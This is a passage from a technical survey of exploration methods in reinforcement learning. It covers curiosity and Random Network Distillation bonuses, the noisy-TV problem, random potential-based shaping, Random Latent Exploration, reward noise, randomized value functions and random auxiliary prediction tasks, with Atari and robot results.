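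Random features did less well than trained features on new levels. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then on another, with curiosity as the only reward throughout. The earlier training helped both kinds of agent on the second level, which has the same daytime colours, but helped only the agent with trained features on the third, which is set at night. The experiment covers only two pairs of levels, so it is at best a hint that random features depend heavily on surface appearance.

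The agents' habit of avoiding death was likewise a by-product of curiosity. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks gets harder to predict as the game goes on, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. But the agents also took risks. Once RND agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they would jump back and forth over a moving skull or step between laser gates, possibly because such moments are hard to reach and so rare in their experience. A curious agent avoids death only to the extent that death leads somewhere familiar, so if a game restarted somewhere new each time, the same reward could teach the agent to die often.

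### Why distances between random features mean something

An untrained network's output can preserve useful information about a screen. The simplest example is a single linear layer, where each of the k outputs is a random weighted sum of the pixels. If the weights, written together as a matrix W, are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/k, then the expected value of ‖Wx − Wy‖² is exactly ‖x − y‖² for any two screens x and y. A single output may be nearly the same for two different screens, but this rarely happens for many outputs at once. The typical relative error in the squared distance is √(2/k), or about 6 per cent with 512 outputs. A random layer can therefore compress thousands of pixels into a few hundred numbers while leaving the distances between screens nearly unchanged.

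This makes random features about as good as pixels, but pixel distance is a poor guide to what matters in a game. Random convolutional networks do better because they apply the same small filters across the whole image, so their features respond to local shapes as well as to the brightness at each point. *Deep Image Prior* had shown how useful this structure is for images before any training. Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a similar benefit in reinforcement learning in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*. For a simulated hopping robot, the screens closest to each other in random features mostly showed the robot in a similar pose. When they changed the background colour at random, pixel distance matched screens by background, while an average over several random networks still matched them by pose.

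Their method, RE3, uses these distances directly. It aims to maximise state entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its visits over states. Calculating entropy would require the probability of every state, so RE3 uses a shortcut: if even the nearest of the agent's past states are far away, it has rarely visited that region. The bonus for a state with random features y is

log(‖y − y′‖ + 1),

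where y′ is its third-nearest neighbour among the stored features. Nothing has to be trained to compute it, and the distance between two given states never changes.

On a version of the Cheetah running task with sparse rewards, a standard algorithm failed alone but reached an average score of 601.6 with RE3 added. In a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, RE3 reached an average return of 0.49 after 2.4 million steps, while a curiosity bonus with trained features reached 0.20 and RND made no progress. In the robot tasks, the random encoder also beat one trained continually alongside the agent and another pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Seo and colleagues suggest that the pretrained encoder didn't help because photographs look too different from the simulator's images. They chose the weight of the bonus by trying several values, separately for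 each Atari game, and this tuning used a little task information.

*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a policy can score well on entropy and still visit some states with vanishing probability. With 20 states, perfectly even visits give an entropy of log 20, about 3.00. Ignoring one state and spreading visits evenly over the other 19 gives 2.94, a loss of less than 2 per cent. But if the reward is in the ignored state, the agent never finds it.

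### The noisy television

Prediction error has a well-known flaw as a bonus. If a maze contains a television and the agent has a button that switches it to a random channel, a curious agent may stay there for good, because it can never learn which channel comes next and the error never falls. Burda and colleagues built this maze, with the goal in the last of nine rooms. Before they added the television, PPO never found the goal without a bonus but eventually reached it nearly every time with curiosity. The television slowed the curious agents drastically, although some still reached the goal with enough training.

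The same thing happens by accident in ordinary games. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, researchers often make the game repeat the agent's previous action at random. An agent on the border between two rooms then can't predict which room it will be in next. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents rewarded for next-screen prediction error ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms, which explains the 400 points in the table above.

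RND was designed to avoid the noisy-TV problem. Its predictor is given the current screen and predicts the target network's output for it, so it doesn't have to guess which channel will come up. With 30 channels, it eventually learns the target's output for all of them, and the television stops producing a novelty bonus. OpenAI called RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem", which is true for a television with a limited number of channels. But real static never shows the same picture twice, and RND can't tell whether a new picture is important. Mhammedi and Cohan, who rely on RND, acknowledge that it can keep assigning high novelty to random observations.

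Another way to handle noise is to reward the fall in prediction error instead of its size. Static produces large errors that never shrink, so it yields no reward. The idea dates from the early 1990s, but measuring improvement has tended to take too much computation for large experiments. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) presents a version that made progress on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND. It was also robust to noise in other games.

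### Newer bonuses built on RND

RND can also neglect some directions when several are unexplored. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *NovelD* (2021), let agents explore four corridors from a common entrance with no task reward. RND agents made about 70,000 visits to one corridor and 26,000 to another, but only about 200 to each of the remaining two. NovelD rewards the increase in novelty from one state to the next, max[novelty(sₜ₊₁) − α · novelty(sₜ), 0], and its full form gives this bonus only on the first visit to a state in each episode. The agent therefore gets the largest bonus for moving from familiar states into unfamiliar ones, and little for wandering within a fairly new region. NovelD agents visited the four corridors nearly equally, between 23,000 and 31,000 times each. NovelD still uses RND's prediction error to measure novelty, so the improvement comes entirely from how it turns that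 error into a bonus.

RND's error has no fixed relation to the number of visits, so two states visited equally often can earn very different bonuses if one is harder for the predictor to learn. Fang and colleagues addressed this with random distribution distillation, which adds noise to the target. Each time the agent visits a state s, the predictor trains on a new draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and variance σ². After n visits, the best possible prediction is the average of the n draws, which has an expected squared distance of σ²/n from μ(s). The distance between the prediction and μ(s) therefore tracks the number of visits, and the method uses it as the bonus. With σ = 0, the method reduces to RND.

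A real predictor is never quite the best possible one, so the count is only approximate. It also yields 1/n rather than 1/√n: after 100 visits the bonus has fallen to a hundredth, not a tenth. Fang and colleagues reported these averages over five runs:

| Game | Random distribution distillation | RND with several targets | RND | PPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,239 | 6,829 | 5,494 | 0 |
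| Private Eye | 11,223 | 6,057 | 3,318 | 198 |
| Gravitar | 3,342 | 3,875 | 3,130 | 99 |
| Breakout | 109 | 69 | 54 | 79 |

The new method scores highest in three of the four games. However, its score on Montezuma's Revenge is almost the same as the 8,152 that RND achieved in 2018, and PPO without a bonus scores 0 here, compared with 2,497 in 2018. Because baseline scores can differ by thousands of points between papers, a lead of two or three thousand within one paper is weak evidence for a better bonus. The Breakout results show that plain RND can lower the score in a game where exploring is easy.

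### Whether the gains extend beyond a few games

Ali Taïga and colleagues tried to remove such differences by pairing every bonus with the same strong learning algorithm, Rainbow. They tested all 60 Atari games, not only the seven hard ones. Averaged over the full set, no bonus did noticeably better than occasional random actions. Each raised some scores and lowered others by about as much, and the gains weren't concentrated in the games that are hard to explore. After 50 million frames, one count-based bonus had raised the score on Seaquest from 4,916 to 19,228 and cut the score on Robotank from 62 to 5. Training for up to a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

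One reply is that they didn't test all of RND. An earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), acknowledges that it used only the bonus formula, without the other techniques that were critical to RND's original score. This makes sense for comparing bonuses, but it means the result doesn't apply to the complete method.

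The learning algorithm may matter more. Rainbow stores old experience and often replays the most instructive parts, so it can learn a lot from a reward it has met only a few times. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that this makes the bonus redundant. PPO discards each batch after a few passes and has to keep finding the reward again, which a bonus helps it do. This would explain why RND performed so well with PPO in Private Eye and Venture but was unremarkable with Rainbow. If so, bonuses compensate for a weakness in the learning algorithm, and the gain depends on how large that weakness is. Some of the "hard" games had also stopped being hard. In Freeway, every method, including random exploration, scored about 33 after 50 million frames.

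Curious agents score points even though they never receive the score. Burda and colleagues' explanation in the curiosity study is that game designers lead players through a game by rewarding them for getting somewhere new. A novelty bonus would then lead agents to points in most games that people enjoy, without containing any information about the particular game. This explanation also fits the failures. In Pong, for example, a long rally is more varied than a quick win, so the bonus favours prolonging the rally over winning the point.

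The explanation applies beyond commercial games, because researchers design their test environments in a similar way. In Burda and colleagues' maze, the agent starts in the room furthest from the goal. In one of Seo and colleagues' grid worlds, the goal is in the furthest corner of an empty room. An agent that heads for unfamiliar places will do well in both, but would do less well if the goal were a few steps from the start.

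However, designers' choices about where to place rewards can't fully explain why novelty bonuses help. The key in Montezuma's Revenge opens a door whether or not it is worth any points, so an agent needs it to reach new rooms. A direct test would keep each game's rules but place the points at random among the states a player can reach. If novelty bonuses still sped up learning, the designers' placement of rewards couldn't be the reason.

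## Rewards drawn at random for each state

RND's bonus keeps changing, so an agent that pursues it keeps getting new places to go. Perhaps these changes account for most of RND's benefit, and it matters little whether the bonus measures novelty. One way to test this is to replace the bonus with a random reward function, which assigns each state a number unrelated to how often the agent has visited it.

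### An agent that earns less of its bonus than random moves do

The usual account of RND assumes that the bonus is largest where the agent has rarely been, and that the agent learns to collect it. In *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal tested both assumptions in an empty grid of about 2,500 cells. Their PPO agent started in one corner, and the RND bonus was its only reward.

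A cell's visit count can only go up, so a bonus that measures novelty should never rise. But in the top-left corner, the RND bonus rose from 0 after 10 episodes to about 0.2 after 20, when it was the highest in the grid. Training the predictor on some cells had changed its errors on others. A larger predictor had the same problem.

The agent also usually collected less of the RND bonus than random moves did. After 10 episodes its policy earned more per episode, 219 against 41, but after 20 episodes it earned 0.6 against 21.5, and after 30 it earned 0.2 against 10.6. Mahankali and colleagues made the comparison at four settings of the term that keeps PPO's policy random, and random moves earned more in 19 of 24 cases.

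This is less damaging to RND than it looks, because an agent uses up the bonus in a region by exploring it. Its current policy will therefore score badly on the remaining bonus even if it explored well. A bonus based on exact visit counts would produce some of the same effect. But the best route under RND's bonus rarely resembled the route the agent took, so it's hard to argue that RND works by steering agents to the most novel states.

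### Random potential functions

Mahankali and colleagues suggested that RND helps mainly because it perturbs the reward in a way that depends on the state. They built a replacement that does this without measuring anything. A network Φ with random weights turns each screen into a number, and moving from screen s to screen s′ earns

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

After every five rounds of training, the method redraws the network's last layer, so every screen gets a new number.

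They tested these random potential functions on 13 Atari games, chosen because RND had clearly beaten PPO on them in earlier experiments. Most agents trained for 50 million frames, with five runs per game. For each game they rescaled the scores so that PPO's average was 0 and RND's was 1, then averaged the middle half of the scores from all the runs.

| Intrinsic reward | Redrawn during training? | Score |
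|---|---|---|
| RND | – | 1 |
| Random potential, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Yes | 0.73 |
| Random potential, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | No | 0.37 |
| Random function of the new screen, Φ(s′) | Yes | 0.40 |
| Random function of the new screen, Φ(s′) | No | 0.45 |
| White noise | At every step | −0.15 |
| None (PPO alone) | – | 0 |

Random potentials recovered over 70 per cent of RND's gain. White noise recovered none of it, so each random number has to be tied to a state. Dropping either the redrawing or the subtraction roughly halved the score. Dropping both did no more harm than dropping one, possibly because that version gave the random reward only a tenth of the weight.

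The results vary a lot between games, from 2.29 on Bowling to −0.80 on Road Runner. A run with random potentials had a 41 per cent chance of beating an RND run on the same game, compared with 19 per cent for a run of PPO alone. The comparison with RND slightly favours random potentials, because Mahankali and colleagues chose their weight and redrawing interval by testing 12 combinations on Venture, one of the 13 games, but took RND's settings from earlier work.

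These games were chosen because RND does well on them, so the 73 per cent doesn't apply to Atari in general. Across 61 games, random potentials matched or beat PPO in 34 and RND in 30, or about half in each case. They also scored below PPO on seven of eight games where RND does clearly worse than PPO. Random rewards therefore seem to share RND's drawbacks as well as its benefits, as we'd expect if the two work in a similar way.

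On Montezuma's Revenge, random potentials averaged 546 points after 100 million frames, compared with 2,496 for RND and almost nothing for PPO. Mahankali and colleagues think that constantly changing the potentials may keep the agent from remembering which regions were promising. RND's bonus tends to fade in rooms the agent knows well, whereas a new random function is as likely to send the agent back to the first room as on to the tenth.

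### Why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

The formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) comes from a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. Adding an intrinsic reward usually changes which policy is best, but they proved that adding a reward of this form does not. This method is called potential-based shaping, and Φ is called the potential.

A short episode shows why. Suppose the agent starts in state A, passes through B and C, and finishes in D. The discounted sum of its three shaping rewards is

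[γΦ(B) − Φ(A)] + γ[γΦ(C) − Φ(B)] + γ²[γΦ(D) − Φ(C)] = γ³Φ(D) − Φ(A).

The terms for B and C cancel, because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained by arriving there. If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(A) remains, which the agent can't affect. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero and the result is the same.

For example, let γ = 0.9 and let the potentials of A, B, C and D be 2, 5, 1 and 0. On the path A → B → C → D, the shaping rewards are 2.5, −4.1 and −1, and their discounted sum is 2.5 − 3.69 − 0.81 = −2. Going straight from A to D also gives −2. Every policy's return from A falls by 2, so the best policy stays the best. If the agent instead earned Φ(s′) on arrival, it could collect 5 repeatedly by returning to B, and might never finish the task.

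The Atari experiments satisfy the theorem's conditions only approximately. The potential changes every five rounds, and the published pseudocode doesn't set it to zero when a game ends.

Shaping can still change how an agent learns, because the agent relies on value estimates that start out wrong. A common way to judge an action is to compare the reward plus the estimated value of the next state with the estimated value of the current one: r + γV(s′) − V(s). Adding the shaping reward turns this into

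r + γ[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [V(s) + Φ(s)].

An agent with shaping and value estimates V computes the same thing as an agent without shaping whose value estimates are V + Φ. A random potential therefore acts like a random change to the agent's value estimates. If Φ(B) happens to be large, the agent overrates state B and goes there more often. The effect wears off as V adjusts, until the potential is redrawn and the agent overrates another state. This would explain why a fixed potential recovers so much less of RND's gain. The effect is also weaker when PPO evaluates actions using rewards over many steps, because the potentials then mostly cancel.

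The benefit of random rewards does not come from shaping, though. When Mahankali and colleagues shaped RND's bonus in the same way, its score on the 13 games fell from 1 to 0.65. But shaped RND had the highest average of any method on six of the eight games where RND does worse than PPO. Cancelling the bonus seems to help when it mostly distracts the agent, and to hurt when the agent needs a lasting incentive to reach distant states.

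Mahankali and colleagues also considered whether the random rewards might favour novelty or high scores by accident. One of their arguments against this was that the average intrinsic reward was close to zero in every game. This is weak evidence, because shaping rewards nearly cancel over a long episode whatever the potential is. A better argument is that the potential was redrawn every five rounds, so a lucky one would soon be replaced.

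### Random Latent Exploration

A reward function that keeps changing is hard to learn from. Random potentials deal with this by keeping each function for several rounds of training. Random Latent Exploration (RLE), which the same three researchers developed with two others, gives the agent the current reward function as an input. The intrinsic reward for reaching state s′ is

F(s′, z) = φ(s′) · z,

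where φ(s′) is a list of features of the state and z is a list of random numbers of the same length. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The method draws a new z at the start of each episode, and the policy and value networks both receive z along with the state.

Take a 3 by 3 grid in which the agent starts at the bottom left and the features are just the coordinates (x, y), each running from 0 to 2. Suppose that z is (0.8, −0.6) in the first episode and (−0.6, 0.8) in the second. The rewards for reaching each cell in the two episodes are:

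| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2 | −1.2, then 1.6 | −0.4, then 1.0 | 0.4, then 0.4 |
| y = 1 | −0.6, then 0.8 | 0.2, then 0.2 | 1.0, then −0.4 |
| y = 0 | 0, then 0 | 0.8, then −0.6 | 1.6, then −1.2 |

An agent that has learned to use z goes to the bottom-right corner in the first episode and the top-left corner in the second. In a 50 by 50 grid with the same two vectors, it would have to go 49 steps right in the first episode and 49 steps up in the second, which random moves almost never produce.

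An agent that couldn't see z would learn from the average of the two rewards, 0.1x + 0.1y, which changes little from cell to cell. The average over all possible directions of z is zero in every cell, so the reward would look like noise to the agent. The score on Venture dropped when Mahankali and colleagues removed z from the networks' inputs.

The example also shows that coverage depends on the features. No vector makes the middle cell the single best cell, because a weighted sum of x and y is always largest at an edge or a corner. A neural network's features can put the highest reward in other places, but nothing guarantees that every state will have the highest reward for some vector.

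In the four-room grid where PPO mostly stayed in the first room, RLE agents spread their visits over all four. RND and NoisyNet, which adds noise to the network's weights, also got beyond the first room. The researchers then put a reward of 1 in the far corner and trained each method five times. RLE and NoisyNet averaged 0.6, while RND and PPO averaged 0.

They also ran RLE on 57 Atari games with the same settings throughout. Its average score was higher than PPO's in at least 40 of them, and a run of RLE was more likely than not to beat a run of PPO, RND or NoisyNet. Neither RND nor NoisyNet had such an advantage over PPO. Some of RLE's gains over PPO were large, as in Road Runner (53,920 against 30,354), but so were some losses, as in Hero (9,669 against 25,496).

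On Montezuma's Revenge, RLE scored 79, far below both RND (4,407) and PPO with no intrinsic reward (2,077). Its random vectors come from the same distribution throughout training, so later vectors are no more likely than earlier ones to lead the agent somewhere new.

The last tests used nine robot tasks in Isaac Gym, a physics simulator. RLE beat PPO on most of them, with the largest gains on two tasks where a robot hand has to turn an object to a target position. Overall, RLE did about as well as RND. Deep exploration can't explain all of RLE's gains over PPO, because RLE drew a new z every 16 steps in these tasks, too often for the agent to follow a long plan. In a pole-balancing task, PPO's performance collapsed halfway through training and RLE's didn't, so the random reward may also make training more stable.

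RLE worked with vectors of 2 to 128 numbers, with three different distributions for z, and with a shallower feature network, as we'd expect if the content of the random rewards doesn't matter. However, the comparison with PPO changed more than the reward. On Atari, RLE used three times PPO's learning rate and a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, and on the robot tasks it had a larger value network. The published results don't include PPO with the same changes, so these differences may account for part of the gain.

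### Whether white noise helps

Both studies found that white noise did badly, but Ma and colleagues reported large gains from it. Their method, Random Reward Perturbation, improved PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) on all nine of their robot tasks, whether the rewards were sparse or dense. With sparse rewards, PPO's average return rose from 0.02 to 97 on a task where a humanoid robot must stand up, and from 0 to 40 on one where an arm must push a block to a target. RND scored 8 and 41 on the same tasks.

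| Experiment | Size of noise | Schedule | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 13 Atari games | 0.1 | Constant | PPO | Slightly worse |
| PPO, Isaac Gym tasks | 0.01 | Constant | RLE | Worse on most |
| PPO, nine robot tasks | 1 | Fades to zero | PPO | Better on all |
| SAC, nine robot tasks | 1 | Fades to zero | SAC | Better on all |

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. In the paper on RLE, Mahankali and colleagues write that white noise significantly degrades performance, but their graphs compare PPO plus noise with RLE. The graphs show that state-dependent rewards work better than noise, but not whether PPO plus noise is worse than plain PPO. Only the Atari test makes that comparison, and there PPO performed slightly worse with noise.

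SAC stores its experience and replays it many times, which could explain some of its gains. Ma and colleagues drew one noise value for each transition and stored the two together, so a transition that drew a high value looked rewarding every time SAC replayed it. The noise then behaves much like a random reward function over the stored transitions. PPO soon discards its data, so a high value has little time to take effect. But PPO improved too, so replay can't be the whole explanation.

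The noise schedule is another possible explanation. Ma and colleagues reduced the noise to zero over the first 30 per cent of training, after which the agent learned from the true reward. Fading it over 10 or 50 per cent gave similar results. Constant noise, by contrast, distorts the rewards until training ends. Fading therefore explains why noise might do little lasting harm, but it doesn't explain how noise got PPO from 0 to 97. Ma and colleagues didn't test constant noise, and neither group compared the two schedules on the same tasks.

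The type of task may matter most. Noise in the rewards pushes the policy network's weights in a random direction at each update, and because one network controls the agent's behaviour in every state, this can make the same action more likely everywhere. In the corridor of 20 states, raising the probability of "right" from 50 to 80 per cent would raise the chance of 20 in a row from about one in a million to one in 87. The noise is just as likely to favour "left", but over many updates the agent may get lucky. A robot that has to travel five units in one direction could benefit in the same way. A uniform shift helps much less in a game that requires a long and varied sequence of moves, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles when rewards are extremely sparse or tasks are very long.

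Noise can also stop an agent from settling on one behaviour too early. Ma and colleagues tested SAC on a task where a car has to climb a hill and is penalised for the force it uses. SAC alone soon learned to avoid the penalty by standing still. With noisy rewards, it kept trying other behaviour long enough to reach the top.

Another possible explanation is that the noise doesn't average to zero. Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020), in *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, added bonuses at random times while training a robot arm to slide a puck. A bonus of −1 helped and a bonus of +1 hurt. These bonuses change the average reward, and lowering every reward can encourage exploration because actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't. The study trained each version only once, so it's weak evidence, but it shows how a shift in the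 average could be mistaken for an effect of randomness.

Ma and colleagues say their noise averages zero, and their PPO pseudocode is consistent with that. Their SAC pseudocode, read literally, replaces negative draws with zero early in training, which would give the noise a positive average. This is probably a notation error, because the same line would also make the noise return after it was supposed to have faded.

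The gains on robot tasks are too large and consistent to dismiss, but they come from one research group. Many of the reported margins of error are 0.00, so they can't reflect differences between training runs. The most useful next experiment would be to run PPO with no noise, constant noise and fading noise on both sets of tasks.

### Randomness that shrinks with experience

In all these methods, the amount of randomness is either constant or follows a schedule. Randomised value functions, which Osband and colleagues developed for deep exploration, make it depend on how much the agent still has to learn. Before each episode, the agent adds a separate random number to every reward in its records and fits a value function to the altered data. It then spends the whole episode following the policy that looks best under that value function.

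Suppose an agent has tried one action 100 times, with an average reward of 0.5, and another 4 times, with an average of 0.3. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each stored reward. The noise in an average of n rewards has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.1 for the first action and 0.5 for the second. The second action will have the higher noisy average about 35 per cent of the time. If it still averages 0.3 after 400 tries, that falls to about 4 per cent. If the agent instead used a random reward function of constant size, it would keep trying the second action as often as before.

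Osband and colleagues show that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, this procedure is exactly equivalent to sampling from the posterior distribution, the range of values that remain plausible given the data. The agent therefore acts in each episode as if one plausible guess about the task were true. For more complicated models, the equivalence is only approximate.

Noise added to past rewards has no effect on actions the agent has never tried, so the method also draws a random prior, a starting guess about the values, and pulls the fitted function towards it. With a neural network, one can add the output of a fixed random network to that of a trained one. Training corrects the sum where there are data and leaves it arbitrary elsewhere. Unlike RND's bonus, a random prior changes the agent's estimates without adding to its reward.

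This produces deep exploration only if the noise stays the same throughout the calculation of values. The agent calculates its values by looking one step ahead, then two, and so on. If it has tried some distant action only once, a high random draw there makes the action look good, and the higher estimate spreads back to the states that lead to it. With a new draw at each stage of the calculation, high and low draws would tend to cancel before reaching the agent's current state. In the grid with the treasure chest, about half of the random value functions correspond to a chest that holds treasure, so the agent needs at most about 2N episodes on average.

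Independent noise can drive exploration if the agent adds it to stored experience and plans with it. *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proved this for problems with a single state. The agent adds random pseudo-rewards to its history and picks the action with the highest average reward, and the total reward it loses by exploring grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices it makes. *Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021) extended the approach to problems with many states by adding independent noise to the training data.

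The random numbers in these methods carry no task information, but the value functions do, because the agent fits them to the task rewards it has seen. As the agent gathers more data, the value functions agree more and more, and exploration stops by itself. Random potentials also amount to random changes in the value estimates, but the size of these changes doesn't depend on how much the agent has learned. The change is as large for a room the agent has explored a thousand times as for one it has never entered, which may be why random potentials fall so far short of RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

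## Random prediction targets that improve the network's features

The random rewards described so far change what the agent tries to maximize. A designer can instead leave the reward unchanged and train the network to predict a random signal as an auxiliary task. RND also trains a network on random outputs, but it rewards the agent for the prediction error. The auxiliary task adds no reward, so it gives the agent no reason to seek out any particular state. It affects behaviour only by changing the features that the agent's policy or value estimates depend on.

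### General value functions

An ordinary value function predicts the discounted sum of future task rewards. A general value function predicts the same kind of sum for any signal, known as the cumulant. If the agent starts in state s, follows a certain policy and receives the signals c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, the general value function is

v(s) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …],

where E means the average over everything that might happen. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) gives a broader definition in which the discount factor depends on the state. With γ = 0 at a door and 1 everywhere else, for example, v(s) is the total signal the agent will receive up to the moment it reaches the door.

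To use random signals, a designer takes M of them from an untrained network. The agent's network turns each state into features φ(s), and a separate set of output weights wₘ turns those features into a prediction for each signal. For a step from s to s′, the combined loss is

L = L(task) + (λ/M) Σₘ [cₘ + γ wₘ·φ(s′) − wₘ·φ(s)]².

The first part is the agent's usual loss. The second part compares each prediction with a target, which is the signal the agent just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. Training treats this target as fixed. The weight λ controls how much the second part counts, and tuning λ can introduce a little task information. The agent never uses the extra predictions to act, so any benefit has to come through φ.

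### The successor matrix

Suppose an agent wanders along a chain of four states, moving left or right with equal probability and staying put if it tries to go past an end. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of times it can expect to be in each state, including the present moment, is:

| Starting state | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.97 | 2.63 | 1.87 | 1.53 |
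| 2 | 2.63 | 3.21 | 2.29 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 1.87 | 2.29 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.63 | 3.97 |

The successor matrix is Ψ = (I − γP)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, γ is the discount factor, and P contains the transition probabilities. Multiplying Ψ by a signal gives the signal's expected discounted sum from each state onward. Successor features, which help an agent switch tasks, also separate dynamics from reward.

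The matrix amplifies some patterns more than others. The patterns below are its singular vectors, and every signal on the chain is a mixture of them. The last column assumes that the signal's value in each state is drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero.

| Pattern | Values in states 1 to 4 | Multiplied by | Share of the future sum's expected squared size |
|---|---|---|---|
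| Constant | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 10 | 91.8% |
| End to end | 0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65 | 2.75 | 6.9% |
| Ends against middle | 0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Alternating | 0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27 | 0.61 | 0.3% |

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, proved that predicting many random signals pushes a network's features towards these main directions. Their model has one row of features per state, collected in a matrix Φ. It assumes that the number of signals grows without limit and that the output weights keep their random starting values. The features then change according to

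dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ + Z,

where Z is a matrix of random numbers that comes from mixing the signals. They settle at Φ = ΨZ, so each feature ends up as the future sum of a random signal. In the chain, nearly 99 per cent of its expected squared size lies in the first two patterns.

A task reward is also a signal, so its value function is Ψ times the reward, and features learned from random signals can suit a task nobody has chosen yet. Lyle and Rowland showed that if rewards in different states are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the top K directions are the best K features for representing the resulting value functions. On the chain, two features chosen this way miss about 1 per cent of the value function's expected squared size, while two random directions miss half. Most of that advantage comes from the constant pattern, which doesn't help in choosing between actions.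 Of what remains without it, the end-to-end pattern alone covers 85 per cent, compared with a third for a random direction.

If the reward is in state 4, the true values are 1.53, 1.87, 2.63 and 3.97. The best fit with two features is 1.33, 2.01, 2.99 and 3.67, so an agent using it would go right, which is correct. If the reward is in state 2, the fit is 2.99, 2.70, 2.30 and 2.01, which wrongly gives state 1 the highest value. A small set of these features therefore works best for tasks whose values change smoothly across the environment.

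The theory leaves out several things that happen in a real agent. The matrix depends on the policy, so its main directions move as the agent improves. Real agents also train their output weights. When Lyle and Rowland allowed this in a simulated four-room grid, a feature at first resembled a smooth pattern but ended up close to the most jagged one. (The network in that test was making many predictions of a reward that was always zero, so the result may not carry over to random signals.)

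### Random signals in Atari games

Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value-Improvement Path*, started from the problem that an improving agent has to represent a whole series of value functions. Features that fit today's policy closely may be bad for tomorrow's. They added several kinds of extra prediction to Double DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, and trained it on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames. One kind used random signals of the form

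c = tanh(100 · [f(x′) − f(x)]),

where f is an untrained network, x and x′ are successive screens, and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. Without the squeezing, the future sum would equal a weighted average of f over the coming screens minus f for the current one. The network therefore has to learn something about where the game is going. A shaping reward, γf(x′) − f(x), would be a useless target by comparison, because its future sum is just −f(x).

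Predicting random signals gave lower overall scores than the other extra predictions, but the highest scores in some games where exploration is especially hard. The most successful extra predictions were of task rewards under the agent's earlier policies, or of a mixture of its past value estimates. These roughly doubled Double DQN's mean and median scores, but they use task information.

Dabney and colleagues also tested how well the features at each stage of training could fit the agent's later value functions. When the network was trained on predictions about earlier policies, lower fitting error went with higher scores later on (a correlation of −0.995). The correlation was +0.37 for random signals, which is the opposite sign and could be due to chance. The test is rough, because fit and score both change during training, but it doesn't support the idea that random signals work by preparing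 the network for its next value function.

Lyle and Rowland tried similar signals on five Atari games, plus a harder version of Pong that hides lost points from the agent. Random signals did well in the games with sparse rewards, most clearly in Montezuma's Revenge. They also helped in games with frequent rewards, which Lyle and Rowland hadn't expected, although training was unstable in Seaquest. The agents with extra predictions used a different optimiser from plain Double DQN, so part of the gain may have come from the optimiser.

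### Features that don't learn from the task reward

Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, tested whether random predictions could train the features by themselves. They divided each screen into 16 patches, used a random linear function to turn each patch into a number, and measured how these numbers changed from one step to the next. A program then generated predictions about these changes, up to eight actions ahead. For example, the network might have to predict the change in patch 3's number on the next step plus the change in patch 7's number on the step after, if the agent moves left and then fires. A game with six actions gets 784 predictions.

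A small experiment shows why conditioning predictions on actions matters. An agent moved at random in a 7 by 7 room while its network learned the value of each cell for reaching a goal by one wall. The policy was fixed, so better exploration couldn't affect the result. Predicting the discounted number of future bumps into walls produced poor features, because cells on opposite sides of the room have the same expected number of bumps but different distances from the goal. Predicting bumps for particular sequences of three moves distinguished all the cells and brought the error to zero. Predicting 64 random signals instead of bumps, for sequences of up to four moves, worked about as well.

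Zheng and colleagues trained agents on 49 Atari games with A2C, an algorithm related to PPO but without the clipping rule. They blocked the task loss from changing the three convolutional layers that produced the features, so only the random predictions trained those layers. These agents scored higher overall than ordinary A2C agents, whose whole network learned from the task reward. When any of three hand-designed kinds of prediction replaced the random ones, the agents did not outscore ordinary A2C. On 12 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments, the agents whose features learned only from random predictions matched A2C's final performance.

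The task reward still had some influence, because it trained the policy that determined which screens the network received. It also trained a layer of 512 units above the features.

Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Proto-Value Networks*, separated the two kinds of learning more completely:

1. They drew 100 random networks, each of which marks a small share of all possible screens as members of a set.
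2. They trained a large network on recorded Atari play to predict how often, with discounting, random moves would lead into each set.
3. They froze this network and trained a single linear layer on top of it, using the game score, for 3.75 million steps.

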